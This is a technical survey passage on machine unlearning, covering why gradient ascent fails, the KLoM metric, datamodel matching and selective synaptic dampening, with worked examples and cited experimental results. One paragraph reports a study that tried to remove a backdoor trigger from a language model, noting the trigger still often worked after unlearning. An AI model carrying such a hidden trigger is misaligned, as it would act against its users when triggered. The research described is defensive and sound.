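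### Damage that later training does not repair

Developers often follow ascent with more training on the retain set to restore the model's accuracy. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues constructed a small example in which this doesn't work. The model has two weights, a and b, and classifies a number x as positive or negative according to the value of ax + bx². The training samples lie at four positions, and the developer withdraws two of the four samples at x = 4:

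| Position x | Label | Original samples | Retained samples | Net count under descent-ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Negative | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | Positive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Negative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Positive | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The best original model classifies 13 of the 14 samples correctly, missing only the one at 3. Retraining on the 12 retained samples gives the same model, which classifies 11 of them correctly. Under descent-ascent, the two withdrawn samples at 4 cancel the two retained samples there. The best fit to the other 10 samples classifies both 3 and 4 as negative. It gets all 10 right but misclassifies the two retained samples at 4, so it gets only 10 of the 12 retained samples right.

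This solution is a local minimum of the loss on the retain set, so any small change to the weights increases the loss. Ordinary training on the retain set therefore leaves the model there, even though a better solution exists.

One possible remedy is to take smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set, as Tran and Woo do to limit instability. The samples at 4 then no longer cancel exactly. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that unequal steps only change how much each set counts, and that for any ratio, another forget set causes the same failure. With steps half as large on the forget set, for example, four withdrawn samples would cancel two retained ones. A developer could choose a new ratio for each forget set instead of fixing one in advance, but would have no reliable way to know which ratio is right without the retrained model.

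### How ascent performed on image networks

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also tested ascent on ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the results with KLoM ("KL divergence of margins"), which Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues introduced in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024). The margin is how far a network's score for the correct label exceeds its scores for the other labels.

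To calculate KLoM, researchers train 100 models on the retain set alone. They train another 100 on all the data and apply the unlearning method to each. For any sample x, this gives 100 margins from retrained models and 100 from unlearned ones, which they sort into 20 bins. If p_b is the share of retrained models in bin b and q_b is the share of unlearned models, then

KLoM(x) = Σ_b p_b ln(p_b / q_b)

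This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms, which is zero when they match. To avoid dividing by zero, the calculation gives an empty bin a share of 0.00001, which caps the score at about 12.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues calculated KLoM separately for the forget set, the retain set and a validation set. For each, they reported the 95th percentile, because an average can look good even when many samples are badly unlearned. They needed at least 80 models of each kind for stable histograms. *Data-Unlearn-Bench*, by Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues, provides ready-made sets of models so that other researchers don't have to train their own. KLoM compares outputs rather than weights, and it evaluates an unlearning method over many runs, so a low score doesn't guarantee that any individual model was unlearned well.

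The experiments used nine forget sets. Three contained 10, 100 and 500 random images, and the other six contained related images, such as dogs facing a similar direction. Georgiev and colleagues had selected these six by analysing how strongly training images influence the model's predictions on one another. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and running time for plain ascent and 48 settings for descent-ascent.

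Most runs either barely changed the original model or broke it. On one set of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On a random set, some ascent runs improved the forget-set score but significantly degraded the model. On related images, descent-ascent gave the best result, improving the forget-set score in some runs without breaking the model. These runs removed 100 images, or 0.2 per cent of the training data, using about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

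Georgiev and colleagues had earlier reported test accuracy for the same nine forget sets, using the settings that gave the best forget-set scores. After plain ascent, accuracy was within one percentage point of the retrained model's for seven sets. The other two were the largest sets of related images, with 500 each. Ascent on one lowered accuracy to 84 per cent, and ascent on the other lowered it from about 88 per cent to 11 per cent, close to random guessing among ten labels. Good accuracy for the other seven sets isn't evidence of unlearning, because a model that had hardly changed would have it too.

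When the forget set contained only ten random images, some ascent runs seemed to unlearn them without harming the model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". Someone who tries many settings and scores each run against 100 retrained models can pick one that happened to stop at the right moment, but a developer with no retrained models can't.

The choice of data can be similarly misleading. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with many near-duplicates, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that the original and retrained models behaved almost identically on the forget set, even with 10 per cent of the data removed. A method that does almost nothing would therefore appear to succeed on this dataset.

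### The missing stopping point

Georgiev and colleagues attribute much of this failure to what they call the missing targets problem, which is that the developer doesn't know what loss the retrained model would have on each withdrawn sample. These losses also differ between samples, so a single stopping time may not suit the whole forget set.

To see this happen, they followed individual CIFAR-10 images through a run of SCRUB, the teacher-and-student method described earlier. At each stage they checked how plausible the unlearned models' average output on an image would be for a retrained model. For many images in the forget set, the output came close to its target and then overshot, at different times for different images.

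To match the retrained model, the loss must rise more on memorised samples than on ordinary ones. Gradients also differ in size. In the one-weight classifier from the previous section, a sample whose correct label has a probability of 0.99 starts with a gradient a tenth as large as one at 0.9. Samples also share weights, so ascent on one photograph raises the loss on similar ones.

Georgiev and colleagues point out that the loss on retained samples can also rise after retraining, if the withdrawn samples had helped the model fit the retained ones. In that case, keeping the retain-set loss as low as possible is the wrong target.

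Georgiev and colleagues examined the stopping problem in ridge regression, a linear model with a unique best solution. They removed 5 of 100 random points in 400 dimensions and measured the distance from the retrained weights after each step. Descent-ascent quickly approached the retrained weights at first, then diverged. Here, a developer could use the size of the retain-set gradient to decide roughly when to stop, but they know of no obvious equivalent for deep networks.

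### Related and unrelated samples

These failures are consistent with the theorem of Melamed and colleagues on shallow networks, which applies only when the samples are nearly orthogonal and so contribute almost separately to the weights. In the example with 100 identical samples, the remaining 80 support the same weight without the other 20, so removing those 20 should leave the weight unchanged. The theorem also assumes a single ascent step of a specified length, which avoids the problem of when to stop.

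The ridge-regression experiment is closer to the nearly orthogonal case. Less than 0.01 per cent of the change needed for unlearning lay in directions that the retained points span. Ascent on the withdrawn points could therefore move the model toward the retrained one at first, but continuing too long moved it away.

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) offers a way to measure cases between these extremes. It uses the dot product g_f · g_r of the average gradients on the forget set and the retain set. For a small ascent step of size η on the forget set, the retain-set loss changes by approximately

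η (g_f · g_r)

The dot product of the forget-set and retain-set gradients is zero when the gradients are orthogonal. When the two sets contain identical samples, the gradients are equal, and the retain-set loss rises as fast as the forget-set loss. The same work shows that the dot product determines how much retain-set performance a developer must sacrifice, at minimum, for a given amount of forgetting.

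A developer can calculate this number without retraining and could use it to spot a conflict in advance. But it relies on the assumption that a higher loss on the forget set means better forgetting, which is wrong for ordinary samples once the loss passes the retrained model's. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues suggest measuring the influence between every withdrawn and every retained sample instead, but they have not yet tested whether this predicts failure.

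### Datamodel matching

Georgiev and colleagues propose giving the model a target output for each sample instead of raising the sample's loss. They first consider an ideal case in which the developer already has a retrained model's outputs on some inputs. The developer fine-tunes the original model to reproduce those outputs on the forget set and a small part of the retain set. The loss is the squared difference between the two models' outputs. It is lowest when the outputs match, so longer training rarely overshoots.

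On CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, a larger image collection, this took less than 5 per cent of the computation needed for full retraining. Training a new model from scratch until it did equally well on the forget set took more than 60 per cent.

Since a developer doesn't have the retrained outputs, datamodel matching predicts them. A datamodel is a formula that estimates a model's output on an input x from the list S′ of samples used in training:

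f̂(S′) = β₀ + Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the samples i in S′

The coefficient βᵢ(x) estimates how much training on sample i changes the output on x. To find these coefficients, Georgiev and colleagues trained many models on random halves of the data and fitted the formula to their outputs. The target for the unlearned model is then

h(x) = f(x; θ₀) − Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the samples i in the forget set

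where f(x; θ₀) is the original model's output. For example, if the original score for "cat" is 6 and the three withdrawn images contributed 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the target is 4. Fine-tuning then moves the score to 4 instead of lowering it indefinitely.

The coefficients also account for the dependence between samples. If many similar photographs remain, each withdrawn photograph has a small coefficient and the target barely changes. When Georgiev and colleagues kept only each sample's effect on itself, the results were no different for random forget sets but worse for related images. This supports Mavrothalassitis and colleagues' argument that an unlearning method has to take relationships between samples into account.

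On KLoM, datamodel matching came close to full retraining and did much better than the earlier gradient-based methods. Those methods often scored worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged. Datamodel matching's test accuracy was 89 to 90 per cent on all nine CIFAR-10 forget sets, slightly above that of the retrained models. Its outputs on some retained and validation samples still differed noticeably from the retrained models' outputs.

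The main disadvantage is the amount of computation the datamodels require. The main experiments used 20,000 extra models, though 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. Training 1,000 models on half the data takes roughly as much computation as training 500 on all of it, which is too much for a single request. Georgiev and colleagues leave this computation out of their comparison because a developer does it once and can use the results for many requests.

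TRAK, another way to estimate the coefficients, used about a thousandth of the computation. It gave worse results than the full datamodels but outperformed the earlier methods. Even the most efficient estimates take at least about as much computation as training the original model. Georgiev and colleagues tested only one removal request at a time and expect that the datamodels might need recalibration after many. They also tested only classifiers with few labels, and say that language models would need further techniques to keep the computation manageable.

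### Later work

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies data attribution to language models by training the model to lower a score that estimates how strongly the forget set influenced a response. Lower scores were associated with outputs closer to those of a retrained model, but the paper acknowledges that formally proving true unlearning is difficult. Masking words in responses about the forget set also lowered the score as the text became less similar to the original. This shows that the score varies with the wording of a response, which is weaker evidence of unlearning than a change in the weights.

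Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can limit the damage from ascent. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) tests NegGrad, an ascent method, on CIFAR-100 with an optimiser that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. This optimiser often halved KLoM on the retain set but brought the model no closer to the retrained one on the forget set.

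In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) show that matching the retrained model can require learning something new. They analysed a small network whose inputs contain two clues to the correct label. The first is a shortcut that works for every sample. The second is a pattern that points to the correct label in the retain set and the wrong one in the forget set. In the full data, the pattern's effects in the two sets cancel out, so the original model relies on the shortcut alone. After retraining without the forget set, the model relies mainly on the pattern, no matter how small a fraction of the data the forget set is.

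In this network, ascent on the forget set eventually produces the retrained model's balance between the shortcut and the pattern. But Dolgova and colleagues prove that if the initial weights are small enough or the shortcut is strong enough, this takes almost as long as retraining, so ascent saves very little computation.

Dolgova and colleagues also tested NegGrad+, a descent-ascent method, on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. After unlearning 20 of the 100 classes, they kept the network's internal layers fixed and trained a new final layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The retrained model reached 90.3 per cent accuracy, the original model 89.7 per cent and the NegGrad+ model 84.4 per cent. They also measured how much of the retrained model's internal response to the flower images was missing from each of the other models, on a scale where zero means nothing is missing.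 The original model scored 0.049 and the NegGrad+ model 0.144, so by this measure NegGrad+ had moved the model further from the retrained one.

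## Selective synaptic dampening: how it picks and shrinks weights

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) edits the original model once, so the developer doesn't have to decide when to stop, as they must with gradient ascent. It shrinks the weights that matter far more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Measuring a weight's importance

The measure of importance comes from work on the opposite problem, how to stop a network from forgetting. A network that learns one task and then trains on another usually loses its skill at the first. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which holds the weights that matter for the old task near their old values. During training on the new task, the network minimises

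L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (c/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ is its importance for that task, and c sets the overall strength. The penalty works like a set of springs, with stiffer springs on more important weights. The idea came partly from studies of mice, in which learning a skill enlarges some of the connections between brain cells and erasing those connections removes the skill.

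For a set of samples S, the importance of weight i is the average squared slope of the loss:

Fᵢ(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (∂ℓ(z; θ)/∂θᵢ)², summed over the samples z in S

Squaring the slopes before averaging them stops opposite slopes from cancelling. If the slope is +3 on one sample and −3 on another, the average slope is zero but the importance is 9, which reflects that a small change in the weight would strongly affect the loss on both samples. This matters at the end of training, when the average slope over the training set is close to zero for every weight.

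These numbers form the diagonal of a matrix called the Fisher information. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose it because it requires only first derivatives, is never negative, and near a minimum equals the second derivative of the loss. That equality requires averaging over all possible labels, weighted by the probability the model gives each, but SSD uses only the true label. In the earlier one-weight classifier with p = 0.9, the slope for the correct label is −0.1, which gives an importance of 0.01. The second derivative is p(1 − p), or 0.09. Most of the difference comes from the wrong label, which has a probability of only 0.1 but a slope of 0.9.

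The diagonal also leaves out how weights act together. Suppose a model's output is u + v and its loss is ½(u + v − 4)², so that training ends with u + v = 4. Raising both weights by 1 increases the loss by 2, while raising u by 1 and lowering v by 1 leaves it unchanged. The diagonal contains only a curvature of 1 for each weight, so the predicted increase is 1 in both cases. The full matrix includes these interactions, but like the Hessian it is too large to store for a deep network.

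Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the approximation by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained to play an Atari game. Noise concentrated on the less important weights lowered the score less than equal noise on all weights, so the diagonal contains useful information. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did just as much harm as the noise on the less important weights. They concluded that the measure is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. In SSD, underestimating a weight's overall importance makes it look more specialised than it is.

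### Fisher Forgetting

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, used the same measure to remove data. Their method, Fisher Forgetting, adds random noise to every weight:

θ′ᵢ = θᵢ + k Fᵢ^(−1/4) nᵢ

Here Fᵢ is the weight's importance for the retain set, nᵢ is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and k sets the strength of the noise. A weight that is 16 times less important than another receives twice as much noise. The noise is meant to obscure what the weights store about the forget set while affecting performance on the retain set as little as possible.

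Golatkar and colleagues originally paired the noise with a step that, for a loss with constant curvature, moves the weights exactly to their retrained values. The noise was meant to cover the error when the curvature varies. The diagonal approximation was too crude for this step in deep networks, so they dropped the step and kept the noise. Fisher Forgetting therefore relies on the original and retrained weights already being close.

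In one experiment, Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images of one class from a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The error on those images rose from 0 to 23 per cent, near the retrained model's 19 per cent, but the error on test images also rose, from 14 to 20 per cent. Their method, unlike SSD, also let them estimate an upper bound on the information about the removed images left in the weights. The bound was about 33,000 nats, or roughly 6 kilobytes, as much as two uncompressed images of this size.

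### The dampening rule

SSD assumes that some weights specialise in the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues had seen signs of this when they trained a network to read handwritten digits twice from the same random start, once with the fives and once without. Some of its image filters differed between the two runs, and others were identical.

Foster and colleagues arrived at their rule by improving a cruder one. Setting every weight with any importance for the forget set to zero would certainly remove the forget set, but it would also destroy the model, because most weights have some importance for almost any sample. Requiring a weight to be several times more important for the forget set than for the other data protects the shared weights. Their last change was to shrink the selected weights in proportion to how specialised they are instead of setting them to zero. The complete procedure has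 four steps:

1. After training, the developer computes each weight's importance over all the training data, F_D, and stores it.
2. When a removal request arrives, the developer computes each weight's importance over the forget set, F_f.
3. The rule selects every weight for which F_f > αF_D.
4. It multiplies each selected weight by β = min(λF_D/F_f, 1).

The threshold α determines how specialised a weight must be before the rule touches it, and λ adjusts how much of a selected weight survives. The limit of 1 prevents a large λ from making weights grow. (The paper's pseudocode instead takes the smaller of the old and the dampened weight, which would leave negative weights unchanged.) With α = 10 and λ = 1, three weights might change as follows:

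| Weight before | F_D | F_f | F_f / F_D | β | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 4 | Not selected | 0.8 |
| −1.2 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 12 | 0.083 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.015 | 30 | 0.033 | 0.017 |

At these settings, every selected weight shrinks by more than 90 per cent, because β is less than 1/10 whenever the ratio exceeds 10. A weight with a ratio of 10.1 therefore keeps less than a tenth of its value, while one with a ratio of 9.9 is unchanged. This is close to pruning (setting weights to zero), even though Foster and colleagues introduced dampening to avoid treating borderline weights so abruptly. The change would begin gradually at the threshold only if λ equalled α, but they tried values of λ only up to 5 when searching for good settings.

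The small remainder of a dampened weight may still be useful. *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) varied both settings on one class-removal task. λ made little difference except at zero, where the rule becomes pure pruning and accuracy fell significantly.

### Why the stored importance includes the forget set

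Selective synaptic dampening compares the forget set with all the training data, so the developer can compute F_D once and then discard the training set. Comparing with the retain set alone would be more natural, but the retain set changes with every request. Foster and colleagues argue that including the forget set in the comparison data makes little difference when it is a small part of the whole.

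It does put a ceiling on the ratio. If the forget set makes up a share s of the data and F_r is a weight's importance for the retain set, then

F_D = sF_f + (1 − s)F_r

Since F_r can't be negative, F_f/F_D can't exceed 1/s. For one of the 100 equal classes in CIFAR-100, this limit is 100, so with α = 10 and λ = 1 each selected weight is reduced to between 1 and 10 per cent of its original value. For one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, the limit is 10, so α = 10 selects no weights.

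This probably explains much of what Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) found in *UnAct* when they reran SSD on a ResNet-18. The best α for removing a class was 8 on CIFAR-10 (ceiling 10), 15 on CIFAR-20 (ceiling 20) and 50 on CIFAR-100 (ceiling 100). CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its images grouped into 20 broader classes. At α = 10 or above on CIFAR-10, and 20 or above on CIFAR-20, the network still recognised the class almost as well as before. Foster and colleagues didn't run into this problem because they removed whole classes only from data sets with at least 20 classes.

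The stored F_D also gradually goes out of date as requests change the weights. Foster and colleagues expected this to matter only after many requests, since each one changes few weights. They thought the worst result would be that SSD needlessly protects weights it has already shrunk. They also warned that accuracy on the retain set must eventually decline, because SSD has no repair step. When Muizz and colleagues removed five classes one after another from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20, accuracy on the removed classes was back above 50 per cent by the fifth request.

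### The original class and face tests

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, and on a vision transformer with 85 million. They removed classes from CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100 and subclasses from CIFAR-20. They also removed five people, one at a time, from a collection of 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities.

Their membership test was a simple classifier trained to separate training images from test images using the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The score is the percentage of the forget set that the classifier labels as training data. Each table cell gives this score before and after SSD, with the retrained model's score in brackets.

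| Removed images and network | Accuracy on removed images | Accuracy on other images | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.9 → 0 (0) | 76.3 → 74.5 (72.8) | 93.4 → 2.2 (1.0) |
| Rocket, CIFAR-100, transformer | 94.7 → 0 (0) | 88.9 → 88.9 (90.1) | 94.4 → 1.8 (3.2) |
| Lamp, CIFAR-100, transformer | 97.2 → 36.9 (0) | 88.8 → 89.1 (90.1) | 95.6 → 0.4 (2.3) |
| Baby, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 72.5 → 0 (0) | 76.4 → 44.1 (73.1) | 92.6 → 5.4 (2.4) |
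| One person's face, ResNet-18 | 97.8 → 0 (0) | 98.5 → 98.4 (100) | 34.4 → 1.1 (0) |
| Rocket within vehicles, CIFAR-20, ResNet-18 | 79.3 → 2.2 (10.7) | 82.5 → 82.4 (81.5) | 89.4 → 10.8 (3.9) |
| Baby within people, CIFAR-20, ResNet-18 | 87.0 → 8.9 (80.0) | 82.5 → 79.3 (81.5) | 90.4 → 1.4 (44.8) |

Removing rockets from the ResNet-18 changed only 1.7 per cent of its weights, or about 190,000. But rockets were one of only two classes on which Foster and colleagues searched for good settings. They then used α = 10 and λ = 1 for all the other CIFAR tests on this network, so those tests are fairer. Removing some of the other classes worked about as well, but removing babies lowered the network's accuracy on everything else by 32 percentage points. Raising α to 20 brought that accuracy back to 73 per cent and still removed the class.

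The face test needed different settings, α = 50 and λ = 0.1, because faces resemble one another more than classes such as rockets and mushrooms do. With these settings, a selected weight keeps less than 0.2 per cent of its value, so it is effectively pruned.

The subclass tests are harder to pass because the target accuracy is no longer zero. A network retrained without babies still put 80 per cent of the baby pictures in the correct class, compared with 9 per cent after SSD. The membership score after SSD was also far below the retrained model's.

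For removing whole classes, by contrast, a trivial edit works as well as SSD. Muizz and colleagues compared the accuracy of edited and retrained networks on the removed class and on the other classes, then summed the two gaps. With the best settings for each of the three CIFAR data sets, SSD came within 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of retraining. Blocking the output for the removed class, with the rest of the network unchanged, came within 0.1 to 0.3 points. Matching a retrained network on these accuracies therefore shows that the edited network has stopped predicting the class, but is no evidence that its weights no longer hold information about the class.

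When Foster and colleagues tested the removal of individual samples, using 100 random images, even the model retrained without them had nearly the same accuracy and membership score as the original. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial data set in which every combination of a colour and a shape occurs exactly once. They tested 20 methods, including SSD, on removing one combination at a time, and only retraining from scratch succeeded for every combination.

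The first limitation of SSD that Foster and colleagues list is that it is not certified. They note that none of the methods they compared it with is certified either.

### Running time

SSD's clearest advantage is speed. Foster and colleagues timed the removal of rockets from the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. SSD took 120 seconds, retraining took 1,805 and Fisher Forgetting took 28,744, or about eight hours. Each time includes about 111 seconds to load the model and calculate the scores, so SSD itself took only about nine seconds. In a similar test on CIFAR-20, computing F_D took 84 per cent of SSD's own time, and the developer can do this before any request arrives.

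Fisher Forgetting was also much less accurate here than in Golatkar and colleagues' experiments. It left the network with 1.2 per cent accuracy on the other classes, about what random guessing among 100 labels would give. Its running time rose almost in proportion to the number of labels, from 3,225 seconds for ten labels to about 6,000 for twenty. This is probably because it averages importance over every possible label, which adds computation for each one, whereas SSD uses only the true label.

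SSD needs so little computation per request that it can also run on small devices. *FiCABU* (2025) describes a processor for such devices that runs an adapted version of SSD.

### Choosing the threshold

The range of α that removes the forget set without damaging anything else varies from task to task. When Schoepf and colleagues removed the rocket class from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the other classes was good from about α = 10, and the membership score began to rise above α = 80. When they removed the same rocket pictures as a subclass of vehicles, the usable range was only 5 to 25. The retained vehicles presumably rely on many of the same weights, so fewer weights reach a high ratio.

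The effect of a given α also depends on how the program averages slopes. Networks process samples in batches, and if a program averages the slopes in each batch before squaring, instead of squaring each sample's slope, opposite slopes cancel. In the earlier example, slopes of +3 and −3 in the same batch would give an importance of 0 instead of 9. Muizz and colleagues found that batch size could determine whether SSD worked at all. With α = 10, removing the baby class left 73 per cent accuracy on the other classes with batches of 64, but only 6 per cent with batches of 256 and 2 per cent with batches of 512. Cancellation probably pushes more weights over the threshold because it lowers F_D more than F_f, since the whole training set is more varied than a single class.

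A developer who wants to remove a whole class may not have all of its images. Muizz and colleagues gave SSD only five CIFAR-10 images of the class, along with F_D from the full training set. Its distance from retraining rose from 0.3 points with all 5,000 images to 90 points. Some networks lost most of their accuracy on the other classes, while others still recognised the class SSD was meant to remove. Retuning α for five images, with the retrained model available for comparison, only reduced the distance to 87.5 points. Importance estimated from so few images is very noisy, and the rule does not limit how many weights it can select.

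Muizz and colleagues were promoting their own competing method, but they tried 90 combinations of settings for SSD and reported its good results with complete classes. On a vision transformer, SSD did worse even with all the images, averaging 79 per cent accuracy on the retained classes and 14 per cent on the removed ones. In one case, accuracy on the retained classes fell to 10 per cent. Their transformer was pre-trained differently from the one Foster and colleagues used, so the results don't directly contradict the earlier ones.

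### Versions without labels or tuning

SSD needs the correct label for every sample in the forget set because the loss depends on it. When Muizz and colleagues replaced all of these labels with one constant label, about 11 million weights, nearly all the weights in the network, ended up different from those produced by ordinary SSD. A wrong label produces a large loss and large gradients, so F_f rises for almost every weight.

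Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, removed this requirement. Their version measures how strongly each weight affects the size of the model's output, whatever the right answer is:

Ωᵢ(S) = (1/|S|) Σ |∂‖f(x; θ)‖² / ∂θᵢ|, summed over the inputs x in S

Here f(x; θ) is the list of scores the model gives to the labels, and ‖f‖² is the sum of their squares. Combining the scores into one number avoids a separate calculation for each label. The selection and dampening steps stay the same, with Ω in place of F. This version suits a company that has an unlabelled catalogue of copyrighted pictures and wants to remove from the model any that it may have trained on.

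Since Ω uses the absolute slope instead of its square, a given α is a stricter threshold in the loss-free version than in SSD. If a weight's slopes are four times as steep on the forget set as on the whole training set, its ratio is 16 under SSD but 4 under the loss-free version, so at α = 10 only SSD selects it.

In the rocket test on ResNet-18, loss-free SSD reduced the membership score to 0 and kept accuracy on the other classes at 75.7 per cent, slightly better than SSD's 74.5. It also removed lamps completely from the vision transformer, where SSD had left 37 per cent accuracy. But for rockets on the transformer, its membership score was 10.6 per cent, against 3.2 for the retrained model and 1.8 for SSD. Foster and colleagues got good results on the ResNet-18 with α from 5 to 25. At α = 1, accuracy on the other classes dropped to 17 per cent, and at α = 50 the network still recognised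 72 per cent of the rockets.

Adaptive SSD deals with the choice of α. Schoepf and colleagues, who designed it to correct mislabelled records, set λ to 1 and rank all weights by the ratio F_f/F_D. Instead of a fixed threshold, the method selects a fixed percentage of weights from the top of this ranking:

percentage selected = log(1 + 100 |D_f| / |D|)

where |D_f| and |D| are the numbers of samples in the forget set and in all the data. With natural logarithms, a forget set of 1 per cent of the data leads to a selection of 0.69 per cent of the weights, and one of 10 per cent to a selection of 2.4 per cent. The percentage grows more slowly than the forget set because Schoepf and colleagues assume that similar samples share the weights that memorise them. They support the formula with experiments and offer no proof that it finds the right weights.

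The adaptive rule prevented the worst failure in the original tests. After it removed the baby class from the ResNet-18, accuracy on the other CIFAR-100 classes was 76.1 per cent, compared with 44.1 per cent under SSD. But a fixed percentage makes the method change weights even when little needs to change. A network retrained without pictures of the sea still classified 91 per cent of them correctly, as part of a broader class of natural scenes. SSD lowered this to 75 per cent and adaptive SSD to 34 per cent. Schoepf and colleagues count the larger drop as stronger unlearning, although it is a larger error when measured against the retrained network.

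### Use on language models

Nearly all the evidence on SSD comes from image classifiers. The formulas can also be applied to language models, which have a loss and a gradient for every text, but the first step is harder to carry out. For a model with 8 billion weights, F_D is another 8 billion numbers, or 32 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each. Computing F_D also requires the original training data. Without that data, a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can't tell which weights matter for what the model learned before fine-tuning.

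Some related methods apply a similar comparison to larger parts of the network. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), cited by Muizz and colleagues, prune whole neurons from a language model if they are much more active on the forget set than on retained text. The method needs no gradients, but pruning a neuron removes everything it does, including any role it has in processing other text.

*RapidUn* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for Fisher Unlearn on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The task was to remove the effect of training examples that let a trigger in the prompt cause unwanted behaviour. After Fisher Unlearn, the trigger still worked 83 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent after gradient ascent, and the two models predicted ordinary text equally well. Several methods use Fisher information, so this is only indirect evidence about how SSD would perform.

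## Where the dampening rule misses a sample's influence

Selective synaptic dampening shrinks each weight whose importance for the forget set, F_f, exceeds α times its importance for all the data, F_D. It can remove a sample's influence only if that influence is in the selected weights and shrinking them undoes it. Either condition can fail, even when the code follows the formulas exactly.

### Samples that resemble many others

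Training on an ordinary photograph of a cat is unlikely to produce the specialised weights that SSD targets. The weights that respond to fur and pointed ears are already shared by thousands of other cat photographs, and one more moves each of them only slightly, so its influence is spread across many shared weights.

The ratio F_f/F_D can't separate one sample's influence on a weight from the influence of the other samples. Suppose the loss has the same nonzero slope with respect to a weight on k of the N training samples and zero slope on the others. If the developer removes one of the k samples, the ratio is N/k. In a data set of 50,000 images, a weight with k = 6,000 has a ratio of 8.3, so at α = 10 the rule leaves it unchanged. A weight with k = 500 has a ratio of 100, so with λ = 1 the rule cuts it to 1 per cent of its value, although 499 of those 500 images are in the retain set. For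 a single sample, α = 10 therefore selects only weights for which k is less than a tenth of N.

When Foster and colleagues removed 100 random CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18, accuracy on those images fell from 95.3 to 93.6 per cent, close to the retrained model's 94.1. But accuracy on the other images fell by slightly more, from 90.7 to 88.7 per cent on average, and varied widely between runs.

The colour-and-shape test by Luo and colleagues provides a much clearer target. Their original model, a small network, assigns a probability of about 1/256 to each of the 256 combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes. A model retrained without the red circle gives it a probability of almost zero, even though the other red shapes and the other circles remain in the data. Averaged over all 256 possible removals, retraining left the removed combination with 0.03 per cent of its original probability, while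 SSD at α = 10 left it with 100.02 per cent.

Even a weight used only for the 16 red shapes would have had a ratio of about 15 in this test, high enough to be selected. The network therefore probably had few weights specialised even by colour.

Layers can also differ in how specialised they are. Foster and colleagues cite evidence that later layers are highly specialised, but SSD uses the same α and λ throughout the network. *FiCABU* argues that SSD can therefore change one layer too much and another too little.

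Foster and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that removing rockets changed only 1.7 per cent of the weights. This helps explain why the network still worked well on other images, but it isn't evidence that the unchanged weights hold no information about rockets.

### Samples that the model fits very well

The dampening rule calculates a weight's importance from the gradient of the loss, which is small for a sample that the model has memorised. In a classifier with two labels, ignoring sign, the gradient for a weight is 1 − p times the rate at which the weight changes the model's score, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The squared gradient contains the factor (1 − p)², which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.000001 at p = 0.999.

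The dampening rule can miss a memorised sample's influence when the model fits some retained samples less well. If the gradients were small on every sample, their smallness would cancel out in the ratio. But if p is 0.99 for 99 per cent of the retained samples and 0.5 for the rest, the average of (1 − p)² is 0.0026, almost all of it from the difficult samples. A weight that stores something about a memorised sample at p = 0.999 then passes the test at α = 10 only if it affects that sample's score about 160 times as strongly as it affects the others. A weight that no other sample uses still passes easily, but the rule misses weights that store the memorised sample and also affect the scores of difficult samples.

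Loss-free SSD avoids this problem because it measures the slope of the model's output, which doesn't vanish as p approaches 1. The tests by Foster and colleagues don't isolate the method's effect on memorised samples.

Vanishing gradients can't explain SSD's failure on the colours and shapes, because each combination had a probability of about 1/256 and so a loss of about 5.5, far from zero.

### Weights that act together

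SSD scores each weight separately, so it can miss information held in a combination of weights. Suppose the outputs for the retained samples depend on u + v, the output for the withdrawn sample depends on u − v, and training ended at u = 3 and v = 1. Setting both weights to 2 would keep the sum at 4 and reduce the difference to 0. But a small change in either weight alone changes both outputs by the same amount. If the losses are about equally steep, F_f and F_D are almost equal for each weight, so the rule dampens neither weight.

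Luo and colleagues also tested an update that treats weights separately but doesn't shrink them towards zero. It uses the influence-function formula, with the diagonal Fisher information in place of the Hessian. After the update, the removed combination kept 93 per cent of its probability. The update also moved the model further from the retrained one, increasing the total variation distance between them from 0.40 to 0.87 per cent. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. The diagonal approximation may not be the only cause, because the influence formula also assumes that removing a sample changes the weights very little.

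### Why zero can be the wrong target

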